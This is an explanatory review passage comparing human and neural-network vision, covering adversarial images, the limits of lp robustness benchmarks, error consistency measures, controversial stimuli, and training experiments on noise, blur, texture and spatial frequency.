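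According to Bartoldson and colleagues, adversarial images made with ordinary networks fool people only when they are seen briefly. This may be because the first moments of human vision share some weaknesses with these networks, and a longer look corrects them. But Elsayed and several earlier collaborators later gave people longer to look and again found an effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes of the kind that make a network confidently call an elephant a clock also influence people.

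An influence of this kind can be real without anyone being fooled. Suppose an experimenter shows two copies of an elephant picture, one altered towards "clock", and asks which looks more like a clock. Participants have to choose, so even a very weak impression can tip the balance. Let the impression of "clock" vary randomly from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and let the alteration raise its average by 0.18. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, people pick the altered copy with probability

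$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.18}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 55\%$$

With enough trials, the experimenter could easily show that 55% is above chance. Suppose the same people were asked to name the picture, and would say "clock" only if the impression of a clock rose 3 standard deviations above its usual level. The alteration would raise their error rate from $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%, to $\Phi(-2.82)$, or 0.24%, whereas a network fooled by the attack gives the wrong name. The 55% therefore shows that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same information, but it does not measure how often people would name the picture incorrectly.

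The answer options can also make people appear to agree with networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and varied widely between participants and images. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses. For example, if an image is mostly yellow and only one option is a yellow object, many people will choose that option without seeing the object in the image. Agreement fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the design.

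*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reaches the more favourable conclusion that people can reliably anticipate how a machine will label such images, including ones that look like television static. The two findings are easier to reconcile if anticipating a label is a different task from seeing the object. For example, a person may guess that a machine will label a striped pattern a zebra without seeing a zebra in it.

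The strongest effects on people come from attacks on robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues report that Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people with small $\ell_2$ changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs, and did so more easily when the attacked network had been made robust first. Extra time doesn't necessarily help people avoid these mistakes, and the team members who labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures had no time limit either. Robust networks probably respond more to the features that people use, so an attacker has to alter those features to fool the networks. Attacks may therefore produce more invalid pictures as networks become more robust, even if the limit $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

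### How well the case for lp benchmarks holds up

Supporters of $\ell_p$ benchmarks can accept that the norms describe human vision poorly and still defend the tests as exact and repeatable, and as a minimum requirement. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the $\ell_p$ test intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. The test assumes that any picture close enough to a labelled photograph can safely take the same label, so people don't have to label every altered picture.

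Anyone can check exactly whether a change stays within the limit of 8/255, but the score is only an upper bound on robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later turned out to be less robust than first reported.

An advantage of an $\ell_\infty$ limit is that results are easier to repeat than with an LPIPS limit. An attack has to bring the image back within the limit whenever it exceeds it, and this step is simple and exact for $\ell_\infty$ but only approximate for LPIPS. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one network using two methods for this step, under the same LPIPS limit, its accuracy was 45.2% with one and 28.7% with the other. LPIPS distances also depend on which network computes them, so two laboratories would first have to agree on the network.

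An $\ell_p$ test is a minimum requirement only if every permitted change leaves the correct label intact. This is plausible for ImageNet at 4/255, where people rarely notice the change. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the answers of Bartoldson and colleagues' raters suggest that this condition fails for about 7% of the test pictures. A low score on that test still indicates a weakness in the network, since most of the pictures that fooled even the best network were valid. Near the top of the scale, however, a higher score could mean that a network keeps the original label when it should change it.

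Meeting the requirement also says little about other changes that people hardly notice. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on 100 ImageNet categories and tested it at the medium strengths in the table above:

| Attack | Pairs that people judged different | Accuracy of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 11% | 55.7% |
| $\ell_2$ | 12% | 3.7% |
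| StAdv | 17% | 4.6% |

Only 0.5% of the test pictures were still classified correctly under all five kinds of attack tested. A network trained against LPIPS-limited attacks raised this to 32.5%, although it had not trained on any of the five.

Many attackers do not need to hide their changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who must get an illegal stream of a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need invisible changes and found none. They also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood every $\ell_\infty$ attack within its limit. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background, and a randomly placed line usually fooled it within about six tries, although the digits remained readable.

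## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

People and models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so researchers also show both the same pictures and compare their answers picture by picture.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the usual measure, error consistency. It starts with $p_{\text{obs}}$, the share of pictures that two observers either both get right or both get wrong. Some of this overlap is due to chance. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected overlap is

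$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency, written $\kappa$, is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the largest overlap beyond chance that two equally accurate observers could have:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, can also measure whether people and models make the same mistakes. It is calculated here from whether each answer is right or wrong. A value of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts.

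Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly, with these results:

| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 70 | 10 |
| First observer wrong | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and they are either both right or both wrong on 80 of the pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to be both right on 64 and both wrong on 4, which makes 68. Error consistency is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

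In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency, $\kappa$, in terms of copying. If two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of successes and failures that one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap, if the rest were unrelated. The two observers in the example overlap as much as if the second had copied 37.5% of the first one's results.

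The correction for chance matters most when both observers are very accurate. Two observers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never get the same picture wrong. In that case $\kappa$ is about −0.05, so 90% agreement is slightly below chance.

### How accuracy limits the score

Two observers with different accuracies cannot fail on exactly the same pictures. Suppose a person labels 60 of 100 pictures correctly and a model labels 95 correctly. They are as alike as possible if the model gets all of the person's 60 right and the person gets all of the model's 5 mistakes wrong too. They then agree on 65 pictures, while chance alone would give 59. Error consistency is (0.65 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 0.15, and no other arrangement of the mistakes gives a higher value. The limit falls quickly as the accuracies move apart:

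| Accuracy of the person | Accuracy of the model | Highest possible $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.78 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.55 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.29 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.00 |

The last row holds for any person because Klein and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is zero whenever exactly one of the two observers is perfect. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) concludes that as a model's accuracy on distorted pictures approaches 100%, its error consistency with people necessarily approaches zero. A developer who improves a model that is already more accurate than people may therefore lower its consistency score without making its vision less human-like.

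This problem affects LAION-C, the benchmark of six artificial distortions. According to Klein and colleagues, Li and colleagues also used error consistency, but without confidence intervals. On the luminance checkerboard, the average person was 53.1% accurate and the best model 98.6%. If two observers had these accuracies on the same pictures, their error consistency could not exceed about 0.03, so a low score would not be evidence that they see differently. On the glitched pictures, where the accuracies were 71.0% and 78.2%, the limit is about 0.81, so a low score would be informative. Li and colleagues conclude from accuracy that human-level robustness is no longer the main challenge for the best models. This could be true even if those models fail on quite different pictures from people.

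Klein and colleagues suggest choosing pictures that people get right half the time. With such pictures, $\kappa$ equals the share of results that the model copies from the person, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes scores easier to interpret, but the model's accuracy still limits how high $\kappa$ can be. A model with 95% accuracy can copy at most 10% of the results of a person with 50% accuracy, because half of the copied results are mistakes and the model is wrong on only 5% of the pictures.

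Researchers often use the average consistency between people as a benchmark for models, but a model can exceed it. Suppose each person gives the typical human result on 90% of pictures and departs from it at random on the rest. Two people then match on 82% of pictures, while a model that always gives the typical result matches each person on 90%.

### Networks resemble one another more than they resemble people

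Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with ten people. The pictures were silhouettes, edge drawings and cue conflict pictures, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. They also tested CORnet-S, a brain-inspired recurrent network, meaning that parts of it process their own output again before passing it on. Its developers had presented it as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. On the cue conflict pictures, the average error consistencies included:

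| Pair | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made nearly the same mistakes as an ordinary ResNet-50, and neither network's mistakes were more like people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. In all three experiments, the networks were also more consistent with one another than people were. Developers often combine several networks so that each can correct the others' mistakes, but this helps less if all the networks fail on the same pictures.

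Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy weren't more consistent with people on cue conflict pictures or edge drawings. They were on silhouettes, but differences in ImageNet accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in consistency. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. Unequal accuracy probably accounts for some of the gap, since people were more accurate than the networks in all three experiments. But the average accuracies on silhouettes, 75% for people and 54% for networks, would still allow a high $\kappa$, up to about 0.56.

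*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 datasets. On sketches, most models still made similar mistakes to one another, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers and whether or not they were trained with labels. CLIP and a few other models with very large training sets were the first to be more consistent with people than with standard networks.

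Averaged over all 17 datasets, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than any model was with them. CLIP came closest. Noisy Student, the most accurate of the 52 models, was among the ten least consistent with people.

On five of the 17 datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict pictures and blur), a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicts its consistency with people, but on the other 12, more accurate models are no more consistent. The limit on $\kappa$ may explain part of this difference. People are more accurate than models on the first five, so a more accurate model is closer to human accuracy and its limit is higher. On the other 12, the best models are already more accurate than people, so further improvement lowers the limit.

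Networks seem to make similar mistakes more because of their training images than because of their design. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports that two networks of the same design trained on very different images share far fewer mistakes than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. Networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same misleading cues.

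### How much of the ranking is noise

A consistency score also depends on which pictures are in the test, and the model-vs-human data have only 160 to 640 pictures per condition, usually seen by four to six people. Klein and colleagues measured the resulting uncertainty with a bootstrap. Many times over, they drew a new set of pictures of the same size at random from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. The middle 95% of these scores form a confidence interval.

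They found that a single comparison needs a lot of data. In simulations with a true $\kappa$ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. That is roughly the size of the whole gap between people and models in the 2021 study. Averages over many conditions are more stable, so the 2021 conclusions don't all fall:

- People are still more consistent with one another than models are with people.
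- No model's interval is separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data cannot show which of two neighbours is more like people.
- The broad order is fairly stable. The average Kendall's $\tau$ between the original ranking and the recalculated ones was 0.88. Because $\tau$ is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, about 94% of pairs kept their order, rather than the 88% that the paper gives.

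Klein and colleagues found similar problems in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and includes error consistency among its tests. A version of CLIP had the highest consistency with people, but the confidence intervals were so wide that any of the top ten models could have been second. These intervals are less certain than the others because Brain-Score doesn't store models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.

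For new experiments, they recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. Above 90%, mistakes are so rare that a few pictures can determine the score.

Confidence intervals account for chance variation but not for unequal accuracy, which lowers model-human scores more often than human-human scores because people's accuracies are closer together. Klein and colleagues considered leaving out the conditions with the largest accuracy mismatch, but these would differ from model to model, so the scores would no longer be comparable. The gap between people and models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size remains uncertain.

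### Difficulty scaled by human accuracy

Averaging over all strengths of a distortion can hide large differences. A light blur that causes people to make a few mistakes and a heavy blur that leaves nothing recognisable both count towards the same score. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead sorted the conditions by how hard people found them, using 14 of the 17 model-vs-human datasets.

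Their difficulty score compares human accuracy under a distortion with human accuracy on undistorted pictures. They first convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, known as its logit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With $\bar{l}_d$ for the average logit on the distorted pictures, $\bar{l}_u$ for the average on the undistorted ones, and $s_u$ for the standard deviation of the undistorted values, the score is

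$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

Suppose people are typically 89% accurate on undistorted pictures, which is a logit of 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, scores (0.85 − 2.1)/0.3, or about −4.2. On this scale, certain settings of blur, high-pass filtering and eidolon distortion are about equally hard, although the pictures they produce look very different.

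Xu and colleagues fitted several bell curves to the scores and found four groups, which they call regimes. They then ranked 31 models in the two middle regimes. The models were convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures together with text.

| Regime | Human accuracy | Which models' mistakes are most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About normal | Not ranked |
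| Near | Moderately reduced | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of transformers |
| Far | Strongly reduced | Vision-language models and transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Not ranked |

The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for transformers and convolutional networks, but its abstract, results and discussion agree with the table. Averaging over both regimes would hide the change of order. Under heavy blur and heavy noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people falls almost to zero.

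People's mistakes support using difficulty as a scale. Xu and colleagues compared which categories people confused under each condition. Conditions of similar difficulty produced more similar confusions, and similarity in difficulty had a much stronger effect than sharing a type of distortion.

#### Misclassification agreement

The ranking combines error consistency with a second measure, misclassification agreement, which compares the wrong labels themselves. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Misclassification agreement uses only the pictures that both observers get wrong and applies Cohen's kappa to the labels they chose. If both mislabel the same ten pictures and choose the same wrong label for six of them, when chance would produce two matches, the score is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5.

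The two measures can diverge. At a contrast of 5%, people largely recognise the same pictures, but their wrong answers have little in common, probably because they guess when they can't make out the object. With one of the eidolon distortions, in the near regime, people fail on different pictures, but those who fail on the same picture tend to choose the same wrong label, apparently because the picture resembles that object.

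Xu and colleagues ranked the models by dividing each model's average score on the two measures by the score people get when compared with one another. No model came close to the human level overall.

#### What the rankings can support

Scaling difficulty by human accuracy makes conditions comparable for people, but it doesn't make models equally accurate. Transformers were often more accurate than the other families in the easier conditions, while convolutional networks lose most of their accuracy under some strong distortions. Both differences in accuracy lower the highest possible error consistency, so the change in ranking may partly reflect accuracy. The difficulty scores come from only four people per condition, so the borders between regimes are approximate.

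The model families also differ in both design and training. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models were trained on far more data. Their lead may therefore come from the amount of data rather than from language. The 2021 results suggest this too, since some models trained on large datasets without language also came relatively close to people. One of the nine models classed as transformers, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network, but a single misclassified model is unlikely to have reversed the order of the families.

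### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Error consistency on distorted photographs depends on how often each observer gives the correct label. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this dependence by using controversial stimuli, which are pictures made so that two models give different answers. They could then test which model people agree with, without needing a correct label.

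Earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020) had produced such pictures by adjusting individual pixels. When one network had undergone adversarial training and the other had not, people tended to side with the robust one. When both were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the picture. Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures and had learned from ImageNet photographs. They worked with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and made each picture as follows:

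1. Choose two of the four networks and two categories, $A$ for the first network and $B$ for the second. The categories came from a list of eight, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship.
2. Let BigGAN generate a picture from 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two categories.
3. Adjust the random numbers and the mixture so that the first network becomes confident of $A$ and the second of $B$.
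4. Repeat this from at least eight starting points and keep the three pictures that produce the strongest disagreement.

With $f_1(A \mid x)$ for the probability that the first network gives to $A$ for picture $x$, and $f_2(B \mid x)$ for the second network's probability of $B$, step 3 minimises

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

This quantity is close to zero only if both probabilities are close to 1. The search tries 22 variants per round and moves towards the better ones. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect it. It produced three pictures for each combination of network pair and ordered category pair. With six network pairs and 56 category pairs, that made 1,008 pictures. Every picture contains something like an object, though not all of them look natural.

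Sixty people took part online. Each judged 168 pictures without a time limit, choosing between the two categories and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every picture received ten judgments.

#### The four networks that shaped the pictures

The table compares each network with people on the pictures made to target it, alongside its robust accuracy on ordinary photographs:

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | Agreement with people's answers |
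|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

Guessing would predict a participant's answer 50% of the time, while the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the picture predicted it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so unclear pictures don't explain the networks' poor results.

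However, the average had to be near 50%. The two networks in a pair give each picture opposite labels, so every participant's answer matches exactly one of them. If people agree with one network on 60% of a pair's pictures, they agree with the other on 40%. The four figures in the table therefore average exactly 50%, and would do so even if all four networks classified pictures almost as people do and the search had found their few failures.

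A single network could still have scored far above 50%, at the expense of the others. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants whose answers followed one network's outputs, and that network agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on its own pictures. The result from real participants therefore shows that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the others, and that each confidently mislabels some pictures that people find clear. It doesn't show how common such pictures are.

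Scores that also account for confidence were slightly more favourable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102. The two transformers' scores were not clearly different from zero.

#### The 17 networks that did not

The stronger evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks listed on RobustBench. Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make or select the pictures, and left out networks closely related to the original four. Nothing in the design forces these 17 to average 50%. On all 1,008 pictures, the average agreements were:

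| Pair | Share of pictures with the same answer |
|---|---|
| Two participants | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks and a participant | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

The gap of 14 percentage points has a confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. It can't be explained simply by people disagreeing among themselves, because the networks were compared with individual people. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the networks' agreement with people above that level is a little over half of that between two people. Of the 17 networks, the best agreed with people on 73.2% of the pictures and the worst on 60.7%.

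The original four networks did about as well as the 17 on pictures made for other pairs, scoring 64.6% to 72.0%. Their drop to about 50% on pictures made for them suggests that many of the failures are specific to one network. A test that uses only pictures made for other networks would miss these failures.

The 14-point gap was still measured on unusual pictures. Reznik and colleagues kept only pictures on which two robust networks disagreed, and similar networks are likely to share some failures, as happened with ImageNet-A. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The selection may also explain why these networks agree with one another no more than they agree with people, whereas networks in the 2020 and 2021 studies made very similar mistakes.

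Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate statistically significantly with size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. With so few networks, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

### Adversarial training and human perception

These results seem to contradict a good deal of evidence that adversarial training makes networks more like people. Reznik and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which pictures designed to control an adversarially trained network also affected people. Feather and colleagues used metamers, pictures that produce nearly the same response inside a network as a given photograph but may look quite different to people. Gaziv and colleagues, whose experiment the previous section described, changed people's answers with small alterations designed on robust networks. Other researchers have used robust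 networks to design pictures that influence neurons in monkeys, and a study from 2026 found that these networks work better for this than ordinary ones.

The model-vs-human data point the same way. The five ResNet-50s trained with different $\ell_2$ limits in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* rank steadily higher for error consistency with people, among 52 models, as the limit grows:

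| $\ell_2$ limit in training | Rank for error consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 40 |
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |

The versions with limits of 3 and 5 were less accurate on the distorted pictures than the version with no attack, so higher accuracy can't explain their better ranks. Klein and colleagues showed that neighbouring ranks are unreliable, but a steady rise from 40th to 5th is harder to explain by chance.

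Both sets of findings can be true. The earlier studies found that robust networks are closer to people than ordinary networks are, and Reznik and colleagues found that a large gap between robust networks and people remains. Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training had already narrowed that gap.

A network can also respond to the same features as people but weigh them differently. Suppose a person and a network both decide between "dog" and "lion" from shape $s$ and fur $t$, where positive values are dog-like. The person answers "dog" if $3s + t$ is above zero, and the network does so if $s + 3t$ is above zero. Making the shape and fur more dog-like moves both towards "dog", so a picture altered in this way to influence the network will also influence the person. But for a picture with a dog's shape and a lion's fur, $s = 1$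 and $t = -1$, the person's total is 2 and the network's is −2, so they give opposite answers. A search for pictures on which they disagree will find ones like this.

Adversarial training does little to prevent this. It teaches a network to give the same answer for all images within a small distance of each training photograph, 4/255 for the networks in Reznik and colleagues' study. Beyond that distance, it does not directly teach the network where the boundaries between categories should be. The generated pictures were not limited to this range, so a network's failures on them do not contradict its robust accuracy.

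Reznik and colleagues therefore don't expect further gains on RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ test alone to make networks more human-like. They point to generative classifiers as an alternative, which learn what pictures of each category look like rather than only how to tell the categories apart. According to Reznik and colleagues, Jaini and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers built from text-to-image generators have nearly human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and make mistakes similar to people's. No one has yet tested whether such classifiers would also agree with people about controversial pictures from ImageNet categories.

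## Experiments on why models fail where people do not

To find out why models are less accurate than people, researchers usually change one thing about a network, most often its training images, and check whether its failures go away. The proposed causes overlap, so one result can often support several of them. For example, models might fail on noisy images because noise is rare in training photographs, because it resembles a texture, or because it consists largely of fine detail.

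### Too little practice with damaged pictures

People see objects through rain, through dirty windows and from the corner of the eye, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of clear photographs. Networks may fail on damaged pictures simply because they were trained on so few of them.

Geirhos and colleagues (2018) also trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on the 16 everyday categories, applying a different distortion to each network's training images. Every network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, so neither the design nor the training method prevents a network from coping with heavy noise.

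Training a network on one kind of noise did not prepare it for another. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Training on a wider range of images barely helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out one type of noise each time. Both did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%.

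Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, object that these networks were trained on far too much noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and continued its training with Gaussian noise on half of the pictures, tuning its strength. They also tried noise from a second network, which learned to fool the classifier while the classifier learned to resist it. The table gives accuracy on clean and corrupted images, and includes results for training on stylised pictures, which are relevant to the texture account below.

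| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without its noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Learned noise and stylised pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

The last column covers only blur, weather and digital corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on these by 4.8 points, so training on one distortion can help with others. The gain is small compared with the difference between 14% and 70% in the 2018 experiment, though the two studies used different test images. Together, they suggest that the benefit of training on one distortion transfers weakly to others, and only under some conditions.

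Recent experiments with other distortions also found partial transfer. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ResNet-50s trained on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric masks generalised to masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to new colours.

#### Practice with blur

Blur is a more plausible source of human robustness than noise, because people see it all the time. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and an object can look out of focus for a moment after the eyes move to it. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight network designs in three ways:

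- on clear pictures only;
- with weak blur, where 69% of the pictures were clear and most of the others only slightly blurred, to match measurements of people's eyes during everyday tasks;
- with strong blur, where five levels from none to very heavy occurred equally often.

Jang and Tong report that blur training significantly improved networks' performance on 14 of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. Training with strong blur helped with every type of blur and pixel noise, and with pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, but not with contrast, saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. Since strong blur helped with only 12 corruptions, the count of 14 probably includes some on which only weak blur helped. Blur training also made the networks' answers on the 17 model-vs-human datasets more like people's.

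These results show only that blur could contribute to human robustness. People also recognise objects in fog and snow, where training on strong blur does not help networks. The timing of the training matters too. In earlier work by Jang and Tong, networks trained first on blurred pictures and then on clear ones soon lost their ability to recognise blurred pictures. If people learned as these networks do, blurry vision in early childhood would not be enough by itself to make them robust.

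### Texture in place of shape

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) finds that networks give the same few answers to almost all very noisy pictures. It proposes that they might fail because they treat the noise as part of the object's surface. People seem to see the noise as a separate layer in front of the object.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested directly whether networks rely on surfaces. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make cue conflict pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An answer of "cat" counts as a shape choice and "elephant" as a texture choice. Any other answer drops out of the calculation:

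$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices} + \text{texture choices}}$$

If a network answers "cat" to 20 such pictures, "elephant" to 60 and something else to 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. The 2019 results were:

| Observer | Shape choices | Texture choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
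| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People saw each picture for 200 ms, so their preference for shape doesn't depend on careful inspection.

Texture is also enough to do well on ImageNet. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes BagNet, a network that classifies images using only small patches and ignores how they fit together. It cannot represent an object's overall shape, yet its mistakes and its sensitivity to different parts of a picture are similar to those of several standard networks. If patches of fur identify most dogs in the training set, learning the outline of a dog would improve a network's training accuracy very little.

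To remove this shortcut, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label. A dog might now have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so texture no longer predicts the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures made 81% of its choices by shape instead of 22%. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together also raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by six points, as the table above shows. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues concluded that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust.

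#### Shape bias without robustness

The stylised pictures made shape more useful to the network, but they also exposed it to a huge variety of surfaces, which could improve its robustness to corruptions whether or not its shape bias changed. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training networks on different combinations of ordinary photographs, edge drawings and stylised pictures. Edge drawings push a network towards shape without varying the style. Across these networks, shape bias and corruption robustness were not clearly correlated, and only training that included stylised pictures produced high robustness. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

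Adversarial training provides further evidence that a network can gain shape bias without becoming more robust to corruption. It strengthens shape bias, according to Wichmann and Geirhos, but Rusak and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with edges, because the adversarially trained network was only 60.5% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell by about 31 points on corrupted images, while the ordinary network's fell by 37.

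The shape bias measure adds to the confusion because it ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. If a network gives ten shape answers, two texture answers and 988 unrelated answers on 1,000 cue conflict pictures, its shape bias is 83%, although it recognises almost nothing in them.

The later experiments undermine the claim that texture bias causes poor corruption robustness, but they do not show that networks see objects as people do. People choose by shape far more often than ordinary networks do, and Wichmann and Geirhos report that this gap had narrowed but not closed by 2021. They also cite an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learning to sort unfamiliar objects relied on shape even when texture was the better guide, while networks did not. People may therefore bring a preference for shape to a new task rather than learn it from the examples.

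### Fine detail and coarse patterns

Texture is mostly fine detail, so the texture explanation is similar to one based on spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern of light and dark repeats across a picture. Fine detail has a high frequency, and gradual changes in brightness have a low one. Pixel noise adds high frequencies and blur removes them, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low ones.

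Averaging neighbouring pixels could protect a network against fine noise but not against fog. Suppose four neighbouring pixels each have a brightness of 100. Fine noise might change them to 120, 80, 120 and 80, which still average 100, so the noise has no effect on the network. A patch of fog might change all four to 120, which raises the average to 120.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive networks are to each frequency. They added a single wave pattern to every test picture, recorded the error rate and repeated this for every possible wave. With $U_{i,j}$ for a wave of frequency $(i, j)$ and length 1 by the $\ell_2$ norm, $v$ for the size of the change and $r$ for a random sign, the altered picture is

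$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to some low ones. Accordingly, both kinds of training improved accuracy on pictures corrupted by noise or blur and reduced it on those corrupted by fog or contrast changes. This would explain why the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench do so badly in heavy fog.

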